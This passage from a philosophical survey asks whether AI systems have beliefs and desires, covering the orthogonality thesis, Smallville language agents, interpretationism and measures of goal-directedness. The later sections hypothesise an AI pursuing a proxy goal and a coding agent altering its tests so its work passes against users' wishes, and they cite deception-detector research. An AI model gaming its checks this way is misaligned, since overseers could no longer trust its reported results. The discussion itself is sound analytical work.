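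An obvious objection is that an agent that acts only to reduce prediction error should look for a dark room and stay there, because darkness is easy to predict. Defenders answer that the agent also has some fixed expectations, such as a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37°C. In the dark room it gets hungry, the error grows, and the only way to reduce it is to go out and eat. Junker and colleagues call this the optimistic version of the theory.

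They think an objection from the philosopher Colin Klein is more serious. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts that it drinks whenever it is thirsty. This prediction has to resist evidence, since otherwise a long time without water would teach the agent to expect thirst and it would stop looking for a drink. But if the agent learns that the tap water is contaminated, it should stop drinking it. The prediction would therefore have to be fixed in one case and open to revision in the other. It could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless other exceptions too. An agent with separate desires can come to prefer bottled water without changing its other beliefs.

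A newer version, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing, adds a separate term for preferences. The agent scores each policy, here meaning a course of action, by its expected free energy:

Expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent expects its observations to leave it about the world. Risk is how far the observations it expects are from those it prefers. The agent is most likely to follow the policy with the lowest total. With Q(o) for the probability of observation o under a policy, and C(o) for the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it, the usual formula for risk is:

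Risk = Σₒ Q(o) × ln[Q(o) / C(o)]

Suppose an agent prefers red to blue, with C(red) = 0.9 and C(blue) = 0.1. Behind the left door it expects red and blue with equal probability, which gives a risk of about 0.51. Behind the right door it expects red with probability 0.1, which gives a risk of about 1.76. If the doors are equally ambiguous, the agent will tend to choose the left one.

Junker and colleagues imagine a similar agent that explores its surroundings and finds only blue. It learns to expect blue, but its preferences are stored separately and still favour red. Because its expectations and preferences differ, they conclude that it is "a Humean creature".

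Some leading proponents of active inference deny this, saying that a preference is just a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution, so the state's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses the distribution, not on what it is called. This seems right, since the agent keeps looking for red however much blue it sees.

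The distinction disappears if the agent learns its preferences from what it observes, because it can't go on disliking something it has learned to expect. In one set of simulations, agents came to prefer whatever they encountered most often. When they met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must like it.

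### Is a stubborn prediction a desire?

The optimistic version is the hardest case for the Humean theory, because one kind of state guides both perception and action. Smith could reply that an agent's expectation of a full stomach is a desire. The expectation persists despite contrary evidence, and the agent changes the world to fit it, so it has a desire's direction of fit. But this reply invites the charge of triviality again, because we would know before examining any design that it contained a desire.

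Sinhababu's account of desire requires more, including effects on feeling and attention. A simulated agent's preference for red and the delivery robot's utilities need not have such effects. On this richer account, engineers have already built machines that act without desires, provided that what these machines do counts as acting. On the thinner account, it isn't clear that any of them acts without desires.

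Klein's objection also suggests a practical reason to build Humean machines. A machine that can change its aims and its picture of the world independently will adapt more easily than one that has to change both together. This might explain why Humean designs are so common even if other designs are possible.

An expected-utility maximiser can be modified to come closer to being moved by belief alone. Suppose we replace the delivery robot's fixed utilities, U(s), with its own estimates, based on evidence, of how good each outcome would be. When it learns that leaflets annoy the residents, its estimate for delivering them falls, and it stops delivering them. The robot revises these estimates in response to evidence, as it would revise beliefs, and uses nothing else to rank the outcomes.

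A Humean will say that the robot has a standing desire to do whatever is good, built into the step that puts the estimates into the formula. An opponent can reply that this step is only part of how the robot works. Someone who believes p, and that p implies q, can infer q without also believing that such inferences are valid. Similarly, the robot might act on its estimates without a further desire to do so. Watching the robot won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it to behave in the same way.

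### The orthogonality thesis

If beliefs about what is good could motivate a machine, a very intelligent one might become good by learning enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against relying on this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.

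The delivery robot shows why this is plausible. If its designers reverse the sign of every utility, the main road is worth −8.2 and the canal path −7. The robot then takes the canal path, where it is most likely to lose the parcel, even though its probabilities and arithmetic haven't changed. Better predictions would only help it find routes where it is more likely to lose parcels.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

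He says that the Humean theory would support his thesis by blocking the objection that intelligence brings beliefs that produce certain motives. But neither version discussed here helps him much. Sinhababu's version rules out motives that come from belief alone, but it applies only to human beings. Smith's covers every possible agent, but it allows beliefs to create new desires.

Bostrom therefore has good reason to argue that his thesis does not depend on the Humean theory. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. First, an intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to override such beliefs. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Third, it might be possible to build a highly intelligent system that pursues a goal but has nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and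 desires.

The first of these works only if the agent keeps its overriding desires. On Smith's view, a rational agent tends to lose a desire if it believes it would not have that desire were it fully rational. The agent might therefore reason its way out of a desire, however strong it was at first.

### Would a good enough reasoner be moved by what is good?

Rationalists, as Smith defines them, think that moral demands on how we act are demands of reason. Kant and Nagel held views like this. If rationalists are right, an agent that sees no reason to avoid causing suffering is making a mistake, and we would expect a better reasoner to make fewer mistakes. A machine that could reason better than every scientist but never recognized that torture is wrong would have a strange gap in its abilities.

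Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be excellent at predicting events and planning his week.

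A rationalist may complain that this makes the thesis true by definition. If intelligence is only skill at finding means to ends, then of course it doesn't supply the ends. But skill at prediction and planning would be enough to make a machine powerful, and the definition doesn't settle whether a machine could become very good at both without also coming to care about what is good. To refute the thesis, rationalists would have to show that it couldn't.

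It is hard to see why this would be so. A machine that predicts what people will do needs to know what they think is right, and perhaps which moral arguments will persuade them. It could use this knowledge the way the delivery robot uses a traffic report, to predict what would happen if it took one course or another. A rationalist might say that such a machine doesn't really understand that torture is wrong. Even if this is true, the machine doesn't need that kind of understanding to pursue its goals.

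The rationalist has a better case against the claim that no machine could be moved by what it finds good. The robot that estimates goodness seems to be moved in this way, whether or not we say it has a standing desire. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together. The thesis leaves open how likely a given way of building machines is to produce one goal rather than another.

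## When does an artificial agent count as having goals of its own?

A programmer might write in a file that a character called Isabella wants to give a Valentine's Day party, and a program might then invite guests, ask what they would enjoy and plan the evening. The sentence in the file helps to explain what the program does, much as a desire would. But the programmer chose the goal, and a different sentence would have led to different behaviour, so it isn't obvious that either the program or the character wants a party.

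### From a language model to a language agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, software picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. They then train it on ratings of its replies so that it produces more of the kind that get high ratings.

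A language model alone keeps no record of earlier conversations and produces nothing until someone sends it text. A language agent combines the model with software that stores memories, queries the model repeatedly and turns its output into actions. Philosophers usually discuss the example of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 such agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) explains that each agent starts with a written biography of its job, relationships and goals. The software records what happens around the agent as English sentences in a "memory stream". It then prompts the network to identify which memories are important and relevant, and to draw general conclusions from them. The network uses this material to write a plan each day, and can revise it if something unexpected happens. Isabella's biography included the goal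 of planning the party. Her agent invited other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

### Where is the goal?

At least four things in Smallville might have the goal of giving a party. We can distinguish them by asking what would remove the goal in each case.

| Possible bearer | What it is in Smallville | What would remove the goal |
|---|---|---|
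| The prompt | The text that the software sends to the network | Deleting the line about the party |
| The character | Isabella, whom the text describes | Describing someone with other interests |
| The trained network | The one network that produces every resident's behaviour | Further training, if the network had the goal at all |
| The whole agent | The network, memory and software working together | Deleting the line and all the plans and memories that came from it |

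The whole agent is a better candidate for having the goal than its prompt, which only states the goal, like a shopping list. If someone deleted the line about the party from the prompt after two days, the agent would probably carry on with the party, because its memory would still contain the invitations and a plan to decorate the café.

The trained network had no lasting tendency to give parties, since it also produced the behaviour of residents who had no such plans. But a network could have goals that persist across prompts. For example, training might make it favour agreeable replies whether it is writing as a café owner or a lawyer.

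Philosophers have begun to debate which of these things, if any, is a mind. According to a summary in the philosophy directory PhilPeople, one paper defends three candidates: a "virtual instance", which is roughly the model as it runs in a single conversation; a persona within such an instance; and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. Someone who says that "the AI" wants something could mean any of these, and evidence that one of them wants it may not be evidence that another does.

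### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is how most people would play against a chess computer. They can't trace its calculations, but they can expect it to take an undefended queen.

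Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best makes sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Dennett also requires the ascription to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This is his answer to the worry that a thermostat would count as wanting the room to be warm. Ascribing desires to a thermostat adds almost nothing, because a simple description of its switch predicts everything it does.

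Isabella's agent is different because, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, little would unify its many conversations that day without the goal of a party. Someone who knew the goal could also predict what the agent would do in new circumstances, such as looking for another room if the café flooded.

Chatbots are harder to interpret because nobody writes a biography for them to act out in every conversation. Frankish observes in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) that if people wrote what chatbots write, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address the question as interpretationists in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

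For an interpretationist, the hypothesis that a chatbot wants to help its user can predict its behavior much better than the hypothesis that it wants to predict text, even though developers first trained its network to predict text. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe without nuts. On many web pages, the most likely text to follow such a request would be another request or a joke. The chatbot instead gives a recipe without nuts, and changes it when the user adds that she has no eggs. The hypothesis that it wants to help also explains some apparent exceptions, such as rude replies to a user who has asked the chatbot to play a rude waiter.

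### An accurate map and nothing to aim at

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of such representations and dispositions.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Other studies suggest that models' outputs depend on such internal states.

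On the Humean view, explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, so the Othello model's representation of the board could supply at most the belief. A model might represent the whole board without favouring any outcome of the game. The Othello model's legal moves are not evidence that it was trying to win.

On dispositions to act, Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion. What matters, they think, is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting some goal is the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Stability matters because an interpretation has to cover many cases at once. If a chatbot recommended saving a forest when a question mentioned the forest first, and building a road when the question mentioned the road first, neither a desire for the forest nor a desire for the road would explain both answers. (Experiments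 on such preferences have become a field of their own.)

Adding memory and a loop to a language model might make its behaviour more stable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language models on their own have stable enough desires to count as agents, but think that language agents do. Perrier and Bennett (2025), however, argue in *Position* that people wrongly treat language agents as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals, when these systems inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them even with external memory. How far this is true depends on the agent. An unreliable network will sometimes misinterpret what is stored in its memory, but Isabella's agent kept to one goal long enough to organise a party.

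### Do most theories of desire count language agents in?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the leading theories of belief and desire, not just interpretationism, and argue that language agents have beliefs and desires under almost all of them.

Stalnaker thought that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, Isabella's agent wants a party. The best candidates for its beliefs are sentences in its memory, such as "Maria is at the café", and the best candidate for its desire is the sentence about the party.

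Representationalists hold that to desire something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role, so the right behaviour is not enough. On Jerry Fodor's version, beliefs and desires must have content, so that beliefs can be true or false and desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied. They must also have causal powers and broadly follow the patterns that common sense expects. Sentences in an agent's memory file have content, and changing them changes what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents even have a language of thought, namely English.

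They also find signs that desire affects attention. In Smallville's software, an agent's goals help determine whether a new observation deserves attention. Scanlon and Sinhababu both connect desire with attention, though in different ways.

However, a sentence in a memory file can describe a desire without functioning as one. Suppose Isabella's biography also said that she longed to see Paris, but this never affected any plan. The agent would then have no desire to see Paris. Fodor's second condition deals with this case, but applying it means examining the network rather than the sentence, to see whether the network reliably produces plans that suit whatever goal the memory states. One could test this by changing "Valentine's Day party" to "chess tournament" and seeing whether the agent starts asking residents if they own a chessboard.

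Under some theories, language agents do not fully qualify as having beliefs and desires. If desires are dispositions to feel pleasure, a system that feels nothing has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so a system with only the other dispositions would be a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists think that having a desire requires a mental organisation like that of human beings, and a language agent may be built too differently to qualify.

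Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that feeling seems inessential to desire. They can conceive of someone acting from duty without pleasure. They add that if intelligent aliens landed, we could discover what they believed and wanted while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The alien example is persuasive about what we could know, but it doesn't quite show that desire could exist without consciousness. Someone might think the aliens' behaviour was good evidence that they felt something.

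Agreement among theories is also limited evidence, because philosophers developed these theories for people and other animals, in which behaviour, feeling, attention and learning normally go together. A theory based on any one of these would classify most animals correctly. Language agents have some of them without the others, so a theory based on the wrong one could misclassify them.

### Puppets, novels and shared networks

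Interpretationism also seems to apply to things that plainly have no minds. A skilled puppeteer could make a marionette behave exactly like someone looking for a lost dog. A novelist could give her characters detailed beliefs and desires and work out what they would do at each stage.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest an extra condition to exclude marionettes and characters in novels. They say that something has no beliefs or desires itself if its behaviour is always explained by someone's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette moves as it does because of the puppeteer's thoughts about its movements, and a character acts as it does because of the novelist's beliefs about its actions. The condition also excludes companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and does so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

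Language agents appear to count as having goals of their own. Park and colleagues specified that the agent Isabella wanted to throw a party, but none of them decided whom she would invite or thought about what exactly she would say.

The network is a more troublesome candidate for the puppeteer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of an agent likely to have produced the text. If so, the network may work out what a person like Isabella would do, much as the novelist does. Any argument that the network itself has beliefs would then strengthen the case that Isabella is only its puppet.

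One reply is that the network is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to a cerebral cortex, and a person is not a puppet of her own cortex. This reply supports attributing goals to the whole agent, but not to the character. It is also less natural in Smallville than in a system with one agent, because the same network produced the behaviour of all 25 residents, which is more like one author writing 25 characters than 25 people each having a cortex. But each agent has its own memory, and the network could be said to serve each in turn without being a separate thinker. The dispute then depends on whether the network has any beliefs or aims beyond those of the agent it is currently serving.

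*Desire homuncularism* gives a different reason for doubting that such an agent has a mind. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's aims come from what its members care about, so they shift when the membership changes. According to the paper, the parts of a genuine mind must likewise constitute its goals and not merely serve them. By this standard, Isabella's agent resembles the company, because it would go on planning the party if engineers replaced its network with a better one.

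### Is pursuing a goal enough for a desire?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that something can be an agent without having desires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he asks what distinguishes the simplest agents from systems such as spam filters. A spam filter and a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning both learn to produce suitable outputs for different inputs. The filter learns only which label is correct for each message, while the robot's learning is also sensitive to instrumental value, which is an output's usefulness for obtaining something later. For example, the robot learns to go down an empty corridor because the corridor leads to a dusty room.

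Acting for reasons is a more demanding kind of agency. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems can be said to do this if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures.

Language agents choose what to do by querying a language model, as Butlin notes in *The agency in language agents*, a response to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Predicting what someone like Isabella would probably say is not obviously a way of pursuing anything, so a language agent might at first seem not to meet even the simplest condition. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université lecture slides on the debate, Butlin considers basic chatbots borderline but counts Smallville's agents as agents, because their memories and reflections let them learn what helps them reach their goals. His clearest case is Reflexion, a system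 that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to do better.

On the slides' account, Butlin then denies that representing a goal and acting on it amounts to desiring it. Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so, already suggests that something more is necessary. Butlin adds two conditions:

- Practical reasoning: the process that selects actions must be one that succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the agent's objectives.
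- Coherence: the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together.

The practical reasoning condition is needed because a process can produce useful plans without having that as its function. If the network's only function is to predict text, a plan that ruins the party isn't a failure as long as a real café owner would probably have written it. Whether a network meets the condition therefore depends on what it has learned to do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to do so. Later training optimises it for other things, and what a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what it does. For networks that developers have also rewarded for completing tasks, Butlin's condition looks much easier to meet than it was for Smallville.

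People's desires tend to fit together because frustration, reflection and experience change them. A woman who wants both to be a surgeon and to avoid the sight of blood will usually give up one of these desires. Isabella's agent had no such process. Its designers fixed its goals, and it reflected on its memories rather than on whether its goals were worth having. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set a related requirement even for agency in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They think an agent's history and surroundings must continually influence its goals, and its goals and actions must influence its history and surroundings in turn.

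The coherence condition is harder to defend as a requirement on every desire. Davidson describes a man with a lifelong yen to drink paint. The yen fits with nothing else he wants, and reflection has never removed it, but most people would say that he wants to drink paint. Butlin may be willing to deny this, since he has argued elsewhere that even hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. He would then be describing an important kind of desire, one that belongs to a person's outlook as a whole, while the Humean theory of motivation needs only a state that moves people to act. Isabella's agent could have a state that moves it to act without having a desire of Butlin's kind.

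The difference matters for welfare because, on a popular theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore argue that if language agents have desires, people may be able to harm them. But satisfying a pointless compulsion like Radioman's doesn't seem to make a life better, so many defenders of the theory count only "genuine" desires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that artificial systems might have desires but no genuine ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a desire is genuine if it arises in the normal way, through reasoning towards the agent's basic goals, and language agents could form desires like this. Butlin's coherence condition would exclude Smallville's agents. If genuine desire requires feeling, every unconscious system is excluded. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious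 experience*, Butlin also says that moral standing may require the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, in which case desires alone would not be enough.

### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan has helped to popularise the idea that language models play roles. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he asks whether it could make sense to call AI agents conscious when they are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour. The same question arises about desire. An actor playing Othello doesn't want to kill anyone, however convincingly he threatens Desdemona. If a network produces Isabella's lines in a similar way, the wish for a party may belong only to the character.

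The actor has desires of his own, such as a desire for good reviews, and these explain why he is on stage, but it is unclear whether the network has any. If it has none, Isabella's goal is the only one that could help to explain its behaviour. An interpretationist will then ask what is missing. Suppose a network produces the words of a thief, and software lets those words control a real bank account. Anyone who wants to predict where the money will go has to consider what the thief wants, even if the thief is only a character.

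Role-play still affects how long a goal lasts. A single new line in the prompt can make Isabella hate parties, whereas telling a person that she hates parties would not make her cancel one. Chatbots fall somewhere in between, because developers train them to keep much the same character in nearly every conversation, and a user may find it hard to change that character for long. The more firmly training fixes a character's goals, the less point there is in denying that the network has them too.

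### Does choosing at random rule out having a goal?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. Software draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Keshet says this variation may look like choice but involves no commitment to any option.

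Randomness doesn't stop something from having a goal, though he is right that it doesn't make something an agent. Suppose that at noon the network gives a probability of 0.6 to Isabella inviting a customer, 0.3 to her hanging decorations and 0.1 to her wiping the counter. If we delete everything about the party, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Her action on a given day is random, but the goal has raised the probability of her doing something for the party from 0.05 to 0.9. A thirsty man who picks one of ten identical bottles at random still wants a drink. Software can also always select the most probable token, which removes the randomness but doesn't settle whether the agent has goals.

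Keshet's deeper argument is that a language model's output, like a thermometer's reading, is about something only because people use it that way. By contrast, when someone sees a dog and thinks that there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet thinks language models don't have thoughts like this because they learn statistical patterns in text without understanding the text. If Keshet is right, the sentence about the party means something only to us, not to the agent.

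Keshet's argument relies heavily on how models work, and such arguments risk a fallacy that Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe in *Going Whole Hog*. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a system that selects tokens statistically may also be doing something else. Keshet could reply that he has shown the system lacks any way for the words to mean something to it. But the Othello model's internal states matched the board almost perfectly even though nobody had assigned them that meaning, as people do with the markings on a thermometer.

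Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a system might still have goals. A dog can want to go for a walk even though nobody thinks it is morally responsible for scratching the door.

### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI risk researcher Nate Soares (2023) says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

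When Soares made this argument, AI systems did badly on long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. He thought these were nearly the same fact. Unforeseeable problems keep arising in a long project, and a system that switched to a new target after each setback would rarely finish. He therefore thought it would be close to a contradiction for AI to succeed at such projects without behaving more as if it wanted things.

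He added that the AI's target might not be the one its developers intended. An AI trained to complete projects might instead pursue something that correlated with completing them during training, just as the cleaning robot might have learned to head for light instead of dust.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, objected in the comments that Soares had conflated two kinds of wanting. A system might be very good at answering the question "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. It would help just as well with Y if asked about Y instead. Software that repeatedly prompted the system with such questions and carried out the answers could finish a long project and overcome many obstacles, but its users could change the target by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test in this way.

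Another commenter described how developers might train a system for a six-month project without giving it a six-month goal. People could review its work every hour and rate how promising each step looked. The system might then aim only at steps reviewers would approve.

AI agents can now do much longer tasks than they could when Soares and Christiano had this exchange. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the tasks models complete about half the time have grown from ones that take a skilled person minutes to ones that take hours. An agent can't do a programming task of that length without recovering from failed tests and abandoning approaches that don't work. In Soares's behaviourist sense, such agents want to finish their tasks, so he was right that this behaviour would come with longer tasks, though he had admitted that the connection seemed to him almost true by definition.

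Christiano's distinction has also held up. An agent that spends a day repairing a program will spend the next day translating it into another language if a user asks. The agent as a whole is persistent, but its target comes from the prompt. The length of the tasks it can finish is therefore weak evidence about whether the trained network has goals that would stay the same if the prompt changed.

Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to develop such goals, but for a different reason. He thought that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. One could look for such a goal by giving an agent many unrelated tasks and checking whether it pursued the same extra outcome in all of them. For instance, it might alter the automated tests of its work so that it passed, even when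 users had told it that passing didn't matter. Editing the prompt would not remove that goal, because the goal would belong to the trained network.

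## Can goals be read off a machine's behaviour or its internal states?

Suppose a coding agent changes the automated tests for its code so that the code passes. It may want a high score and know that the user would object, or it may want to help the user and wrongly believe that the tests were faulty. Either combination of desire and belief explains what it did. The difference matters because evidence that the tests were sound should stop the agent in the second case but not in the first.

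Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. An animal's beliefs are easier to infer from its actions because we can usually assume that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. A dog that keeps scratching at a cupboard, for example, probably believes there is food inside. We have no such agreed list of desires for language models, so both their beliefs and their desires are uncertain.

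A model's beliefs are also hard to test, because a prompt meant to change them may instead lead the model to play a part. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They take this as a sign that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. When prompts put it in invented scenes, such as guarding a secret facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Chatbots that only talk are also hard to assess because they have no other behaviour to check their statements against. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually trust what she does.

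### How many goals fit the same behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation can't work out its goal without assuming something about how the agent gets from goals to actions. They call this process the agent's planner.

For example, a mouse that always runs to the cheese might be any of these:

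- It wants cheese, and its planner picks the best way to get what it wants.
- It wants to avoid cheese, and its planner always picks the worst way to get what it wants.
- It wants nothing, and its planner sends it to the cheese regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first explanation, though we would normally choose it because it seems simplest. In any reasonable programming language, they argue, the third kind of explanation is among the shortest to write down. The second is about as short as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the planner. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a sensible agent, which they can't get from observation alone.

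How much this should worry a Humean depends on what a desire is. On Stalnaker's definition, the second mouse wants cheese after all, because it has true beliefs and reliably gets cheese. But if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure, the mouse might not want cheese, because it could dread every piece it reaches without its movements showing this.

Knowing what an agent wants doesn't fully reveal its beliefs either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that aims at good outcomes and has learned exactly how well treatments A and B work. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. With one model of how blood pressure affects the outcome, the AI will expect B to succeed in 80% of these patients and A in 20%, while with another it will expect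 A to succeed in 80% and B in 40%. Both models fit all the earlier results equally well, so the AI's earlier choices don't show which treatment it will now prefer.

Past behaviour can still rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can be certain that a competent agent will reject a given option in a new situation. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new situation resembles ones that were already common. In the medical example, the condition fails for both treatments.

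Experiments reveal more than observation alone. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 introduction for mathematicians, describes an agent that chooses between two treatments as the circumstances change. An agent that chooses well switches at the point where it expects both to be equally good. An observer who knows what the agent values can use that point to calculate how effective the agent believes the treatments are. The observer again needs two parts of the triad to find the third. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes the same point about its own method, which infers an agent's model of the world from its behaviour and goal.

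Software can sometimes infer both beliefs and desires, but only with added assumptions about the agent. The program in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers them from the paths of simulated agents. It chooses from a fixed list of possible goals and assumes that the agents take fairly short routes. The researchers knew the agents' true beliefs and desires, so they could check the program's answers, but nobody can check answers about a chatbot this way.

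### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

If we assume that agents pursue their goals more or less competently, we can ask how strongly their behaviour supports attributing a particular goal to them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices if we suppose that it has the goal.

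In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese either to its left or to its right. To measure how far it is directed at getting cheese, they first work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at each level of competence, from random movement to perfect choice. They then find the level that best predicts this mouse, and compare the accuracy of that prediction with a random guess. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the result is:

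Goal-directedness = p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) + ln 2

If it makes the best choice 90% of the time, this comes to about −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

| Chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because its avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

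The score measures evidence for a goal, not the strength of a desire. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area on a grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area, the best strategy scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more strategies would have succeeded. Similarly, a woman who would find water whichever way she walked would score 0 for wanting water, however thirsty she was.

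The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any program that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. Researchers have to look at something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

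A Humean could take a high score as evidence of a disposition to bring something about. The score would not show anything more than that, since Radioman would score highly for wanting radios on. It also could not show that action requires desire, since the delivery robot could get the same score whether it used fixed utilities or its own estimates of what is good.

### Does the agent use the abilities it has?

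A mouse with a poor sense of smell may go the wrong way half the time and score 0, even if it badly wants cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability. They compare what an agent achieves with what it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − chance score) / (full-ability score − chance score)

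If an agent scores 6 on a task where random choices would earn 2 and full use of its abilities would earn 10, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A less able agent that could score at most 6 would have a goal-directedness of 1 with the same score, because it made full use of its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so it needed several to be confident of a block's height. To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks using height estimates with errors of that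 size.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions also required it to build the towers, with one action in five going wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appearing.

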